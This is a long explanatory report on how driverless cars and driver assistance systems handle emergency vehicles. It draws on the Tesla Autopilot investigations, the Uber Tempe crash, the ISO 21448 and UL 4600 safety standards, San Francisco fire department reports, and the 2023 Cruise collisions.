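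They also built a fix that combines the original detector with a second one retrained on images with added emergency lights. On two of the detectors, it raised average confidence by 0.20 and the lowest confidence scores by 0.33, and it ran fast enough for driving. Most robotaxis also have lidar and radar, which can detect a parked fire engine whatever its lights do to the camera image, but they still need the camera to see that the lights are flashing.

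### Tesla Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

Feldman and colleagues began their research because Teslas had driven into parked emergency vehicles while Autopilot was engaged. Autopilot is a driver assistance system, not an ADS. It steers and controls speed, but the driver must keep watching the road and take over when necessary. Autopilot crashes therefore involve a driver's lapse as well as a system limit, and are poor evidence of how a robotaxi would behave.

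NHTSA opened an investigation in August 2021 after counting eleven crashes since January 2018 in which Teslas hit vehicles at first responder scenes. It later added six crashes and removed one because the parked vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) covers the resulting 16 crashes, including some with road maintenance trucks, and lists 15 injuries and one death. In June 2022 the agency upgraded the investigation, which by then covered an estimated 830,000 cars.

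All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways. In the crashes with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact, long enough for a car at 30 m/s (67 mph) to travel 240 metres. In the eleven crashes with detailed data, the cars had registered hands on the steering wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. A driver could satisfy the system's checks without watching the road, and nine of the eleven cars gave no alert about the driver's attention until the last minute before the crash. Four of those nine gave none at all during that stretch of Autopilot use.

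The agency then examined 956 crashes of all kinds in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of a Tesla hit something in its path, and these crashes killed 14 people, according to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024). They include collisions with trucks and pedestrians, so the death toll is not specific to emergency scenes. Investigators could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard in 109 of the crashes, and in 59 of those it was at least five seconds.

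Tesla filed a software recall in December 2023 to strengthen the controls that keep drivers attentive. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, having found a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. The agency also opened an inquiry into whether the recall was an adequate remedy. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

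The recall addressed driver inattention but did not explain why Autopilot had failed to respond to the parked vehicles. NHTSA had asked Tesla in October 2021 about updates meant to improve the detection of emergency lights in low light, which suggests that detection was part of the problem. When Feldman and colleagues sent the agency their findings, it replied that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing lights. But the researchers had no access to Tesla's detector, so their experiments establish only a possible cause of the crashes.

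### Choosing a response

The earlier a robotaxi detects an emergency vehicle, the more time it has to yield. Suppose a fire engine is approaching an intersection on the cross street at 15 m/s (34 mph). If the taxi's microphones pick up the siren when the engine is 150 metres away, the taxi has 10 seconds. If a building hides the engine and the cameras first see it at 40 metres, the taxi has 2.7 seconds. A taxi travelling at 10 m/s and braking at a comfortable 2.5 m/s² needs four seconds to stop, so in the second case it would still be moving when the engine arrived.

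The 10-second estimate is optimistic for cheap microphones. Sun and colleagues discarded their recordings from beyond 100 metres because the siren was hardly perceptible, and detecting it at 100 metres leaves 6.7 seconds. If the software needs four seconds of siren before it responds, 2.7 seconds remain, which is no more than the camera gave.

Direction also affects the time available. An engine behind a taxi moving at 10 m/s gains 5 metres each second, so it takes 30 seconds to close a gap of 150 metres. If the two approach head-on at the same speeds, they meet in six seconds.

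The taxi then has to infer the fire engine's path, including routes through red lights or oncoming lanes that its prediction software normally treats as very unlikely. A map shows which streets the siren could be on, and gaps in the traffic suggest where a wide vehicle could get through. Tracking the siren's bearing also helps. If the bearing stays the same while the siren grows louder, the two vehicles are probably on course to meet.

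The right response depends on the emergency vehicle's path and the taxi's own position. In common cases, the taxi should do what a human driver is required to do. It should pull over for a fire engine behind it, wait for one on the cross street, and clear the intersection if it is already in it. If the fire engine is coming head-on down a street too narrow for both, the taxi may have to reverse, which it can do only if nobody is behind it.

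Other fixed rules besides stopping at the first sound of a siren also fail. A taxi that always pulls to the right may end up half in the lane beside a row of parked cars, leaving the emergency vehicle less room to pass. One that always keeps moving until it finds a free kerb may enter an intersection at the same time as a fire engine. In 2023, a Cruise robotaxi collided with a fire engine after entering an intersection on a green light.

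Even a complete set of rules depends on uncertain estimates. Suppose the software calculates a 60% chance that the fire engine is behind the taxi and a 40% chance that it is on the cross street. Driving through the intersection would clear the lane if the engine is behind, but could put the taxi in its path if it is on the cross street. Pulling to the kerb before the intersection is safe in both cases, so it is the better choice until the engine's direction is clearer. If the kerb is full, the taxi may have to slow down and gather evidence for another second or two, which leaves it less time to act.

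After a fire engine passes, the car still has to decide whether to keep yielding, because a second engine may be following. The second siren is easy to confuse with the first as the first engine drives away.

### Digital alerts

Emergency vehicles can also transmit their positions, which can warn cars even when the view is blocked or the street is noisy. The best-known US service is Safety Cloud, from the Chicago company HAAS Alert. When a crew switches on its emergency lights, the system sends an alert over the mobile phone network to nearby connected cars and navigation apps. *HAAS Alert*, a page from GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, gives the warning time as up to 30 seconds. With 30 seconds' warning, a fire engine travelling at 15 m/s would be 450 metres away, well beyond the range of the microphones that Sun and colleagues tested.

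More than 5,000 US agencies had installed the system by July 2026, on vehicles including fire engines, tow trucks, school buses and snow ploughs, according to Axios' *Digital emergency alerts could help reroute robotaxis* (2026). The alerts appear on the screens of nearly 3 million Jeep, Dodge, Ram, Chrysler and Volkswagen vehicles, and tens of millions of other drivers receive them through Waze or Apple Maps. S&P Global's *ŠKODA expands Traffication system with HAAS Alert to more European countries* reported in February that the network was active in 13 European countries.

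Detroit adopted the system for all its fire vehicles and some police vehicles after a ten-month pilot with ten fire vehicles (Andrews, 2025, *Detroit rolls out alerts for safer police and fire response*). The city counted 108,531 alerts to drivers during the pilot, but that count does not show how many drivers moved aside or whether fire engines arrived sooner.

Robotaxi companies have been slower to use the service. HAAS Alert's *Robotaxis to Get Boost from Safety Cloud* (2024) announced a version for driverless fleets that sends a company's driving software and remote staff the locations of emergency vehicles and incidents. Agencies can also use it to mark places where they do not want driverless cars, temporarily or permanently. More than two years later, HAAS Alert was in contact with all the major robotaxi companies but had announced no pilot or deployment with any of them. Its chief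 strategy officer, Brock Aun, told Axios that the companies were reluctant to rely on cloud-based technology and preferred sensors on the vehicle.

The self-driving truck company Kodiak uses the network to alert nearby drivers when one of its driverless trucks stops on the shoulder. According to The Trucker, Kodiak may later add the ability to receive alerts from first responders.

Aun argues that a car with only onboard sensors will not detect a hazard until the car is very close to it. That is a fair description of a silent street closure, but it is overstated for approaching sirens, which microphones can pick up around a corner. The companies' caution is also reasonable, because a missing alert does not mean that the road is clear. Most of the tens of thousands of US police and fire agencies are not on the network. A car may also lose its mobile connection, and if an alert arrives two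 seconds late, a fire engine travelling at 15 m/s is already 30 metres from the reported position.

An alert also does not show whether the emergency vehicle will turn at the next corner or cross into the oncoming lane, so the taxi still has to predict its path. At the scene, the alert marks the parked fire engine but not the hose across the road or the officer redirecting traffic a block away. A fleet would learn of those through the network only if someone at the agency had marked the area as closed.

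## 2018 to 2022: Safety standards for hazards nobody listed

A car can detect someone seconds in advance and still fail to predict their path. KPBS (2019) reported that an Uber test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. An automated driving system was driving the car, a modified Volvo SUV, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

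The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet away. The software classified each object, for example as a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted its path from the usual goal of that class and the object's earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software discarded its earlier positions, so it treated a person who had been moving for seconds as a new object.

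| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
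| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later it determined that it no longer could. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but no alert sounded when the delay began. The operator had been streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before impact.

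When the delay ended, a second design rule allowed the software to brake at its limit of 7 m/s² only if that would prevent the collision. By then it could not, so the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. If it had braked at the limit from 1.2 seconds before impact, and the brakes had reached that force at once, it would still have hit her, but at less than 20 mph.

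The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention and that Uber's inadequate safety culture contributed. Five months before the crash, Uber had cut the number of operators per car from two to one. It had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking during tests, to avoid radar interference.

Pedestrians were to be expected on that road. At the NTSB's request, the city counted 66 there in one day, although a nearby concert may have raised the number. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators' training covered jaywalkers. But the software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing from a person's movement only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class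 changes, to allow for jaywalking, and to brake even when braking can only make a collision less severe. The company told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact, according to Fortune (2019).

### Hazards without a fault

The car reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and Uber's software discarded the tracking history and delayed the braking as designed. The crash therefore fell largely outside ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for electrical and electronic faults, which assumes that a system is safe if it works as intended.

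ISO 21448 covers hazards of this kind under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). The international standards body ISO published the first full edition in June 2022, replacing a preliminary version from 2019 (ISO, 2022). The new edition extended the standard to every level of driving automation and added a clause on monitoring vehicles after release.

The standard defines a functional insufficiency as a gap in the specification or a limit in technical performance that contributes to hazardous behaviour only when a triggering condition, a specific circumstance on the road, activates it. ISO gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes on a highway. The poor classification is the insufficiency, and the circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition. In Tempe, Herzberg's crossing activated both a performance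 limit and a specification gap. The software could not recognise a person pushing a bicycle, and nobody had required it to expect jaywalkers. NHTSA used the term "functional insufficiency" in 2026 in its dispute with developers over emergency scenes.

The standard divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the vehicle's behaviour in them is hazardous. Engineers shrink the known hazardous area by changing the system, and the unknown hazardous area (Area 3) by searching for scenarios they have missed. ASAM's *Evolving Landscapes of Collaborative Testing for ADAS & AD* summarises the goal as safe behaviour in known scenarios and a sufficiently low chance of meeting unknown, unsafe ones.

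A "known" hazard has to mean one that the people who write the requirements know about. Uber's trainers and operators knew about jaywalkers, but the software requirements did not cover them.

### A fire engine in the oncoming lane

Suppose a robotaxi developer applies ISO 21448 to a fire engine that approaches a blind intersection in the oncoming lane of the cross street. The developer first specifies that the taxi should yield without stopping inside the intersection. The hazards are that the taxi might drive into the engine's path or stop where the engine needs to pass. The developer also sets an acceptance criterion, say no more than one hazardous failure in 10,000 such encounters.

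The engineers then look for insufficiencies and the conditions that would trigger them. At this intersection, the conditions include the blocked view, the echoing siren and the fire engine driving in the oncoming lane. The insufficiencies may include prediction software that nearly rules out the engine using that lane and planning software that gives too much weight to the green light.

ISO 21448 lists several kinds of remedy. The developer can modify the system, for example by making the prediction software account for oncoming lanes whenever the taxi detects a siren. The system can also hand control to someone else, but this is little use when the taxi is empty and there are only seconds to act. A third option is to restrict what the taxi does. In the earlier example, a taxi had 2.7 seconds once a fire engine came into view. With half a second to react and the same comfortable braking,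 it can stop in that time only if it is travelling at 5.4 m/s (12 mph) or less. So the developer might have the taxi slow to 12 mph near blind intersections whenever it detects a siren.

The developer tests sensing, planning and braking separately, then tests the whole vehicle. It varies the fire engine's speed, the position of the building and the space at the kerb, and checks the results against the acceptance criterion. It must also use long road tests or simulation to look for hazardous scenarios that its analysis missed, and estimate the risk that remains. After release, it monitors the fleet and repeats the analysis when it finds something new.

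The process handles the fire engine well because someone has already listed it. It relies on search to find scenarios that nobody has listed, and if the long tail is heavy, even a long search misses most of them. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that the standard assumes developers can make their specifications complete enough before deployment.

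They also criticize how the standard defines hazards, which concentrates on physical injury and dangerous behaviour by the vehicle, mainly crashes. A developer could count the delay that a stopped robotaxi causes an ambulance as a hazard, but little in the definitions would prompt it to.

### What a scenario catalogue leaves out

Developers usually organise such tests in a catalogue. ISO defines a scene as a snapshot of the road and everyone on it, and a scenario as a sequence of scenes linked by actions and events. The German research project PEGASUS developed a scenario model with six independent layers, according to *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020). The layers separate features such as road layout, moving vehicles and weather, so engineers can change one while keeping the others fixed.

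Varying the values of a scenario's features explores that scenario thoroughly but doesn't reveal which scenarios are missing from the catalogue. Five features with ten values each produce 100,000 versions of the blind intersection, all with a fire engine coming down the oncoming lane. A police officer waving the taxi backwards appears only if someone adds a feature for that.

Recordings of real traffic can supply scenarios that no engineer would invent, but they also have gaps. Crash databases omit incidents without a crash, such as an ambulance waiting behind a stopped car. Recordings of human drivers contain few of the situations that driverless cars create, such as a car stopping on a fire hose and staying there. Koopman and Widen mention a robotaxi that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, an event that would probably not appear in a catalogue made from human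 driving.

A company may also record an event and never use the recording. Uber had made 50,000 trips along the Tempe route, and its operators occasionally encountered people crossing mid-block, so it probably had examples of what its software was missing.

### UL 4600 and the safety case

Underwriters Laboratories, a US standards organisation, published UL 4600 in April 2020 as a standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* explains that the standard focuses on the quality of the developer's argument that the car is safe, and does not test the car itself. The head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit sat on the panel that worked on the standard.

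That argument is the safety case. It starts with a claim, breaks it into smaller claims and supports each of those with evidence. Koopman (2021), a principal contributor to the standard, gives the example of a claim that a system avoids pedestrians. To support it, the developer must show that the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around them and stops if it cannot.

The main claim might be that the taxi does not obstruct emergency vehicles such as fire engines. The developer would have to show that the taxi recognises them in time, predicts their paths, finds a place out of the way and can leave if it has stopped in a bad position. Microphone tests might support the claim about recognition, but they would not show whether the taxi can find space on a street with no free kerb. Dividing the main claim into parts like this makes missing evidence easier to notice.

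The standard also contains long lists of prompts, which Mobility Engineering likens to asking "Did you think of that?" Some prompts are mandatory, some are recommendations, and others warn of common pitfalls. The lists are deliberately incomplete, and developers must add whatever else applies to their vehicle and its ODD.

In describing the standard's scope, UL (2023) gives an example that begins, "A crowd has spilled into the street at a fire scene." There are hoses, burning debris and broken traffic signals, and injured people are calling driverless taxis to take them to hospital. The standard requires the developer to argue that the risk is acceptable, but it does not require a taxi to carry those passengers or even to operate there.

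Excluding fire scenes from the ODD does not remove that obligation, because the developer must then show that the exclusion is safe. In UL's example, a developer may exclude snow but must still deal with unexpected snow during a trip, perhaps by arguing that the car will stop in its lane and that this will happen too rarely to matter. The same argument would be much weaker for a fire scene, where a car stopped in its lane may block the fire crew.

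### Checking the argument on the road

UL 4600 requires developers to keep testing the assumptions in a safety case with safety performance indicators. In *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators*, Koopman and Kane (2021) define an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument. The number of fire engines a self-driving taxi has encountered is not an indicator, because no number would contradict a claim.

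Lagging indicators count harm or incidents that have already happened, while leading indicators are meant to give warning beforehand. The standard does not accept lagging indicators alone, according to Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*. A set for emergency vehicles could look like this, with invented thresholds:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold | Type |
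|---|---|---|---|
| The taxi recognises emergency vehicles in time | Share recognised at least five seconds before they reach the taxi | At least 99% | Leading |
| The taxi seldom yields to nothing | False alarms per 1,000 miles | At most one | Leading |
| The taxi does not delay crews | Encounters in which it blocks a crew for more than ten seconds | At most one in 1,000 | Lagging |

Rates of missed sirens and false alarms should be considered together, because software that always reported a siren would never miss one. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), UL 4600 calls for both error rates as evidence that perception works.

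One blocked crew would not disprove the third claim, because the threshold allows for some. Suppose the fleet has 5,000 encounters a month and blocks crews at exactly the permitted rate, an average of five a month. It would still block six or more in about 38% of months by chance, so six cases would be weak evidence against the claim. Twelve would be strong evidence that the claim is false, because 12 or more would occur by chance in only about 0.5% of months.

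Counting the encounters is harder. If a taxi fails to detect a siren, its log may omit the encounter, and its recognition score stays high. The developer therefore needs an independent record, such as fire dispatch times, crews' complaints or the digital alerts that some emergency vehicles already transmit. Ratiu and colleagues warn that a claim can be false even when its indicator shows no problem, and they propose a second layer of monitoring for harm that no lower-level indicator predicted. A fire department's complaint in a month of perfect recognition scores would be such a case, and would suggest that the indicators were measuring the wrong thing.

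Ratiu and colleagues describe responses for when an indicator crosses its threshold, from lowering speeds to closing off areas or grounding the fleet. A large fleet encounters the same hazard more often, so its operator has less time to choose a response.

### Who checks the safety case

A company that writes its own safety case can choose the claims, the evidence and the thresholds. Koopman and Widen acknowledge that UL 4600 leaves developers to define what "safe" means. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) made clear when it published the first edition that the standard sets no acceptable level of risk and no pass mark. The standard requires an independent assessor, but *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by one of the main contributors, explains that the assessor can work for the developer. The assessor mainly checks whether the case is complete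 and traceable, and the developer does not have to publish it. A company could therefore write a tidy safety case to support a decision it has already made.

Supporters reply that the flexibility lets one standard cover different technologies, and that a written argument gives colleagues and assessors specific claims to challenge. Indicators add a test that the argument's writers do not fully control, since events on the road can contradict those claims. *Maintaining a Healthy Safety Culture in Autonomous Vehicle Development and Operations* (2026) proposes using the standard and its indicators to build a culture of learning and accountability within a company.

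The Tempe crash supports part of this reply. Uber's self-driving unit had no formal safety plan at the time, and writing one might have exposed how much the design depended on a single attentive operator. But Uber's supervisors rarely reviewed the video from the cameras pointed at its operators. Indicators would not help either if nobody with the authority to stop the fleet looked at them.

TRL, a British transport research organisation, proposed giving part of that job to the state. Operators would collect the indicator data, and a regulator would set safety targets and thresholds in consultation with manufacturers. The regulator would then compare the results with conventional driving, and the reports would help assess whether a vehicle still complied with the safety case submitted for its approval. This answers the paperwork objection better than an internal assessor does, because the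 developer would no longer choose the threshold its own fleet must meet.

US federal policy was much looser at the time of the Tempe crash. NHTSA invited developers to submit safety self-assessments, but did not require or approve them. In 2019 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make them mandatory and evaluate them. According to UL Standards & Engagement, a bill called the BUILD America 250 Act would require manufacturers of driverless trucks used in interstate commerce to have a safety case showing that a truck with an ADS is at least as safe as one without. The bill would not cover robotaxis, but California's rules of April 2026 already require safety cases for them. Those rules also address first responders directly, through avoidance areas, instead of leaving the subject to the developer's safety case.

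The standards have changed little since 2023. In June 2026, BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), the British edition of ISO 21448, was current but under review, and the third edition of UL 4600, from March 2023, was still the latest. The delivery company Gatik bases its safety case for driverless trucks on UL 4600. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for highly automated vehicles and supplements them with UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083.

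## 2022 to 2023: San Francisco's fire department and the Cruise collisions

In San Francisco, firefighters' reports became the main independent record of how robotaxis behaved around emergency crews. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, began charging for driverless rides in June 2022, at night and in part of the city. Waymo ran driverless cars there too. Neither company disclosed how often its cars obstructed a crew, and California's regulators did not collect the figures. Firefighters reported such cases as "Unusual Occurrences". By June 2023 the department had renamed the form "Autonomous Vehicle Incident", according to Mission Local (2023), a local news site that published 55 of the reports.

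### What the firefighters reported

Some cars drove into emergency scenes. On 22 January 2023, a Cruise car kept moving toward crews and hoses at a fire on Hayes Street until a firefighter smashed its window. On 21 March, during a windstorm, two Cruise cars drove through caution tape and caught fallen transit wires on their roofs. They continued uphill until the tension in the wire stopped them. The wires had no power, but the cars apparently had no way to detect that.

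Other cars stopped in the way of fire crews. On 14 July, a Cruise car blocked the only two places where a ladder truck could have set up at an occupied apartment building that was on fire. On 5 August, a Waymo car stopped between a fire engine and a burning car, so firefighters had to carry a charged hose around it. In June, driverless cars trapped Engine 2 in its station twice in three days, once for more than two minutes during an urgent call and once for more than eight minutes.

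Cars also drove over hoses. A wheel can catch an empty hose and pull it hard enough to sweep firefighters off their feet, and a full hose can burst and cut off the water. The City and County of San Francisco's *San Francisco's Application to Rehear Resolution TL-19145* (2023) describes both dangers.

Firefighters often could not get a stopped car to move. On 9 May, a Waymo car stopped behind a fire truck that was backing into its station. A firefighter pounded on the window and reached a remote attendant, who could not move the car and said the firefighter couldn't either. The window then rolled up mid-conversation, and the truck had to drive around the block. On 28 July, a firefighter put a traffic cone on the hood of a Cruise car to keep it still. Cruise asked the firefighter to remove the cone so that it could move the car remotely, but the firefighter left the cone there until someone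 came in person.

The reports contain the crews' accounts but not the cars' data, and the companies disputed some complaints. In a video taken after a mass shooting in the Mission District in June 2023, someone shouts that a Cruise car is blocking emergency vehicles. Cruise insisted the car had handled the situation properly, and SFist (2023) described the claim of interference as technically unproven.

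### Why the totals differ

The published counts cover different periods and different kinds of event. *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders*, the city's presentation to state regulators by Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023), gives the fire department's own figure. Strong Towns' *San Francisco's "Robo-Taxis" Are Causing More Than Headaches* has the highest count of interference with emergency vehicles.

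| Count | Period | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 29 May to 31 December 2022 | Unplanned stops reported to the city, mostly by Cruise cars | City and County of San Francisco |
| Almost 600 | June 2022 to June 2023 | All street interference reported by the public and city staff, including erratic driving | City and County of San Francisco |
| 18 | Up to about the end of May 2023 | Written fire department reports of interference | City and County of San Francisco |
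| 39 | 2023, up to late June | Robotaxis blocking first responders | SFist |
| About 50 | 2023, up to 7 August | Written fire department reports of interference | Nicholson and colleagues |
| 55 | Up to 8 August 2023 | Written fire department reports of interference | Mission Local |
| Over 70 | From May 2022 | "Disruptive episodes" involving emergency vehicles | Strong Towns |

Written reports roughly tripled between the end of May and early August. The rise could reflect more driverless cars on the road, firefighters becoming more willing to file reports, or both, and the counts alone aren't enough to tell which.

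The reports also lack a reliable denominator. Cruise said its cars had more than 168,000 interactions with emergency vehicles in the first seven months of 2023. Even if all 55 reports had involved Cruise, that would be about one report per 3,000 interactions. But Cruise did not define an interaction, and the figure may include every parked ambulance its cars passed. The city also did not present a comparable log for human drivers, so the reports show that robotaxis caused a new problem for crews, but not whether they blocked crews more often per mile than human drivers did.

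### The August 2023 vote

Meanwhile, Cruise and Waymo were asking the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, for permission to expand. Cruise could already charge for driverless rides in part of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., and could offer free ones anywhere at any hour. It wanted to charge throughout the city, day and night. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, said in July that San Francisco could absorb several thousand of its cars; the company had about 390 at the time.

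The commission heard both sides on 7 August, three days before the vote. Nicholson, the fire chief, testified that a fire can double in size in one minute and that "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles". Most firefighters do not carry phones on emergency calls, so they had to reach the companies' remote staff through a car window or ask a dispatcher to call. Cruise said it took 14 minutes on average to retrieve a stranded car, based on 177 retrievals. The city noted that this count left out cars that blocked crews but later moved without a retrieval team.

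The city wanted the commission to let the fleets grow in steps, each depending on public performance data. It also asked for cars that recognised caution tape and obeyed people directing traffic, and for a faster way to close off areas around emergencies.

Cruise replied that it had met the commission's requirements and that the technical performance of its cars was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Waymo said it had trained 2,500 first responders, including more than 900 from San Francisco's police and fire departments. City officials answered that the training did not address the current problems. Crews learned how to disconnect a car's power, for example, but their main complaint was about how the cars drove. Dozens of organisations and individuals supported Cruise's application, including groups representing blind people, who expected driverless cars to make travel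 easier.

Cruise had reported five collisions under its paid driverless permit, none of which caused an injury. That was encouraging, but the record was short. Even Cruise's roughly 3 million driverless miles in the city by August were fewer than the 3.9 million injury-free miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires for a comparison with human drivers.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023) called interference at emergency scenes hazardous but approved Cruise's request without limits on hours, area or fleet size. The commission's 2020 rules set no standard for past performance, and it regarded the cars' technical ability as the DMV's responsibility. It also declined HAAS Alert's proposal to require digital alerts.

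The commissioners voted 3 to 1 in favour of each company. The dissenter was Genevieve Shiroma, who had asked for a delay until the companies explained how they would keep their cars out of emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021 and did not recuse himself, according to a second Mission Local article (2023).

The commission followed its own rules when it judged Cruise's plan for protecting passengers and deferred to the DMV on driving. But state regulations set no limit on how often a driverless car could obstruct an ambulance or fire engine.

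### The collision with a fire engine

A week after the vote, shortly after 10 p.m. on 17 August, a Cruise robotaxi and a fire engine collided at Turk and Polk streets in the Tenderloin. The engine was answering an emergency call with its lights and siren on, according to a police statement reported by Fortune (2023). An ambulance took away the robotaxi's only passenger, whose injuries Cruise described as non-severe.

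Cruise said that its car had entered the intersection on a green light and that the fire engine had struck it. The city said the car had violated the Vehicle Code by failing to yield. Both accounts can be true, because a car must yield to a siren even when it has a green light.

According to Cruise's *Further update on emergency vehicle collision* (2023), the software identified the siren as soon as the sound was distinguishable from the background noise. Buildings hid the cross street, a difficulty that Cruise said human drivers share, but the company reported that the software recognised the engine almost immediately once it came into view.

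The software was less successful at predicting the engine's path. Cruise said this was harder because the engine had moved into the oncoming lane to get past a red light. The software identified the risk of a collision and braked, which slowed the car but did not prevent the crash.

Cruise did not mention any response to the siren before the fire engine came into view. InsideEVs reported that Cruise later updated its software so that its cars would slow down when they detected a siren. This suggests that they had not done so consistently before, and that the car may not have acted on its earliest warning.

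Whether that warning gave the car enough time to stop depends on its speed and how early it detected the siren, and Cruise gave neither figure. At 10 m/s, a comfortable stop takes four seconds, while braking hard at 7 m/s² takes about 1.4. If the car had four seconds' warning, it could have stopped comfortably, and the main failure would have been in planning. Even hard braking would not have stopped it within one second, so with that little warning it would have needed better microphones or a slower approach to the blind corner.

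Another Cruise car crashed elsewhere in the city the same evening, according to KTVU's *Cruise will comply with DMV request to cut fleet in half*. The DMV then asked Cruise to halve its fleet, to no more than 50 cars by day and 150 at night, and the company agreed. The cut reduced encounters with emergency vehicles without improving how each car handled them. Cruise addressed the handling through software updates, which also covered fire hoses and caution tape. The company conceded that "unique and unpredictable situations" might still arise, NBC Bay Area reported.

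### The pedestrian collision of 2 October

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, an empty Cruise robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were crossing Market Street side by side on a green light. A pedestrian was in the far crosswalk, against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the robotaxi's path, and the Nissan's driver fled. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet.

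Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. It filed both firms' reports with the commission (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the reports' timelines, and the following table is based on that combined timeline.

| Seconds from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
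|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane, after it has sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software commands steering and braking, at 19.1 mph |
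| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its left front wheel then runs over her |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins another stop |
| 8.8 | The robotaxi comes to rest |

The software had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. About two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software checked only whether either would enter the robotaxi's path. It did not check whether they might hit each other or where the pedestrian might land if they did. After the collision, the software tracked her only intermittently. It eventually braked because it detected something in the road ahead.

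Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the pedestrian. It estimated that people take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night, and would then have needed more than a second to brake. It also wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her.

That last conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that the robotaxi could have avoided her completely by starting to brake when she landed in its lane. Responding earlier, when the Nissan hit her, would have left a wider margin. The robotaxi was then about 23 metres from where it later struck her, and with half a second to react and comfortable braking at 2.5 m/s², it could have stopped in about 16 metres. Koopman argues that the robotaxi should also have slowed earlier, because it was accelerating toward a pedestrian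 in a crosswalk, possibly in breach of California law.

### How pulling over caused further harm

Cruise's software set the car's response to a collision based on an estimate of the collision's severity. The car was designed to make an emergency stop and stay put after the most serious collisions, and to pull over out of traffic to reach a minimal risk condition after less serious ones.

The software used the object's last tracked position to determine where the impact had occurred. The pedestrian was lying close to the front of the car, where the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose the less severe response.

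The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so even this response should not have required it to move. But the edge of the lane was wrong in the stored map, and the software did not treat the car's position as a suitable place to stop. The car set off again a twentieth of a second after stopping. A side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them.

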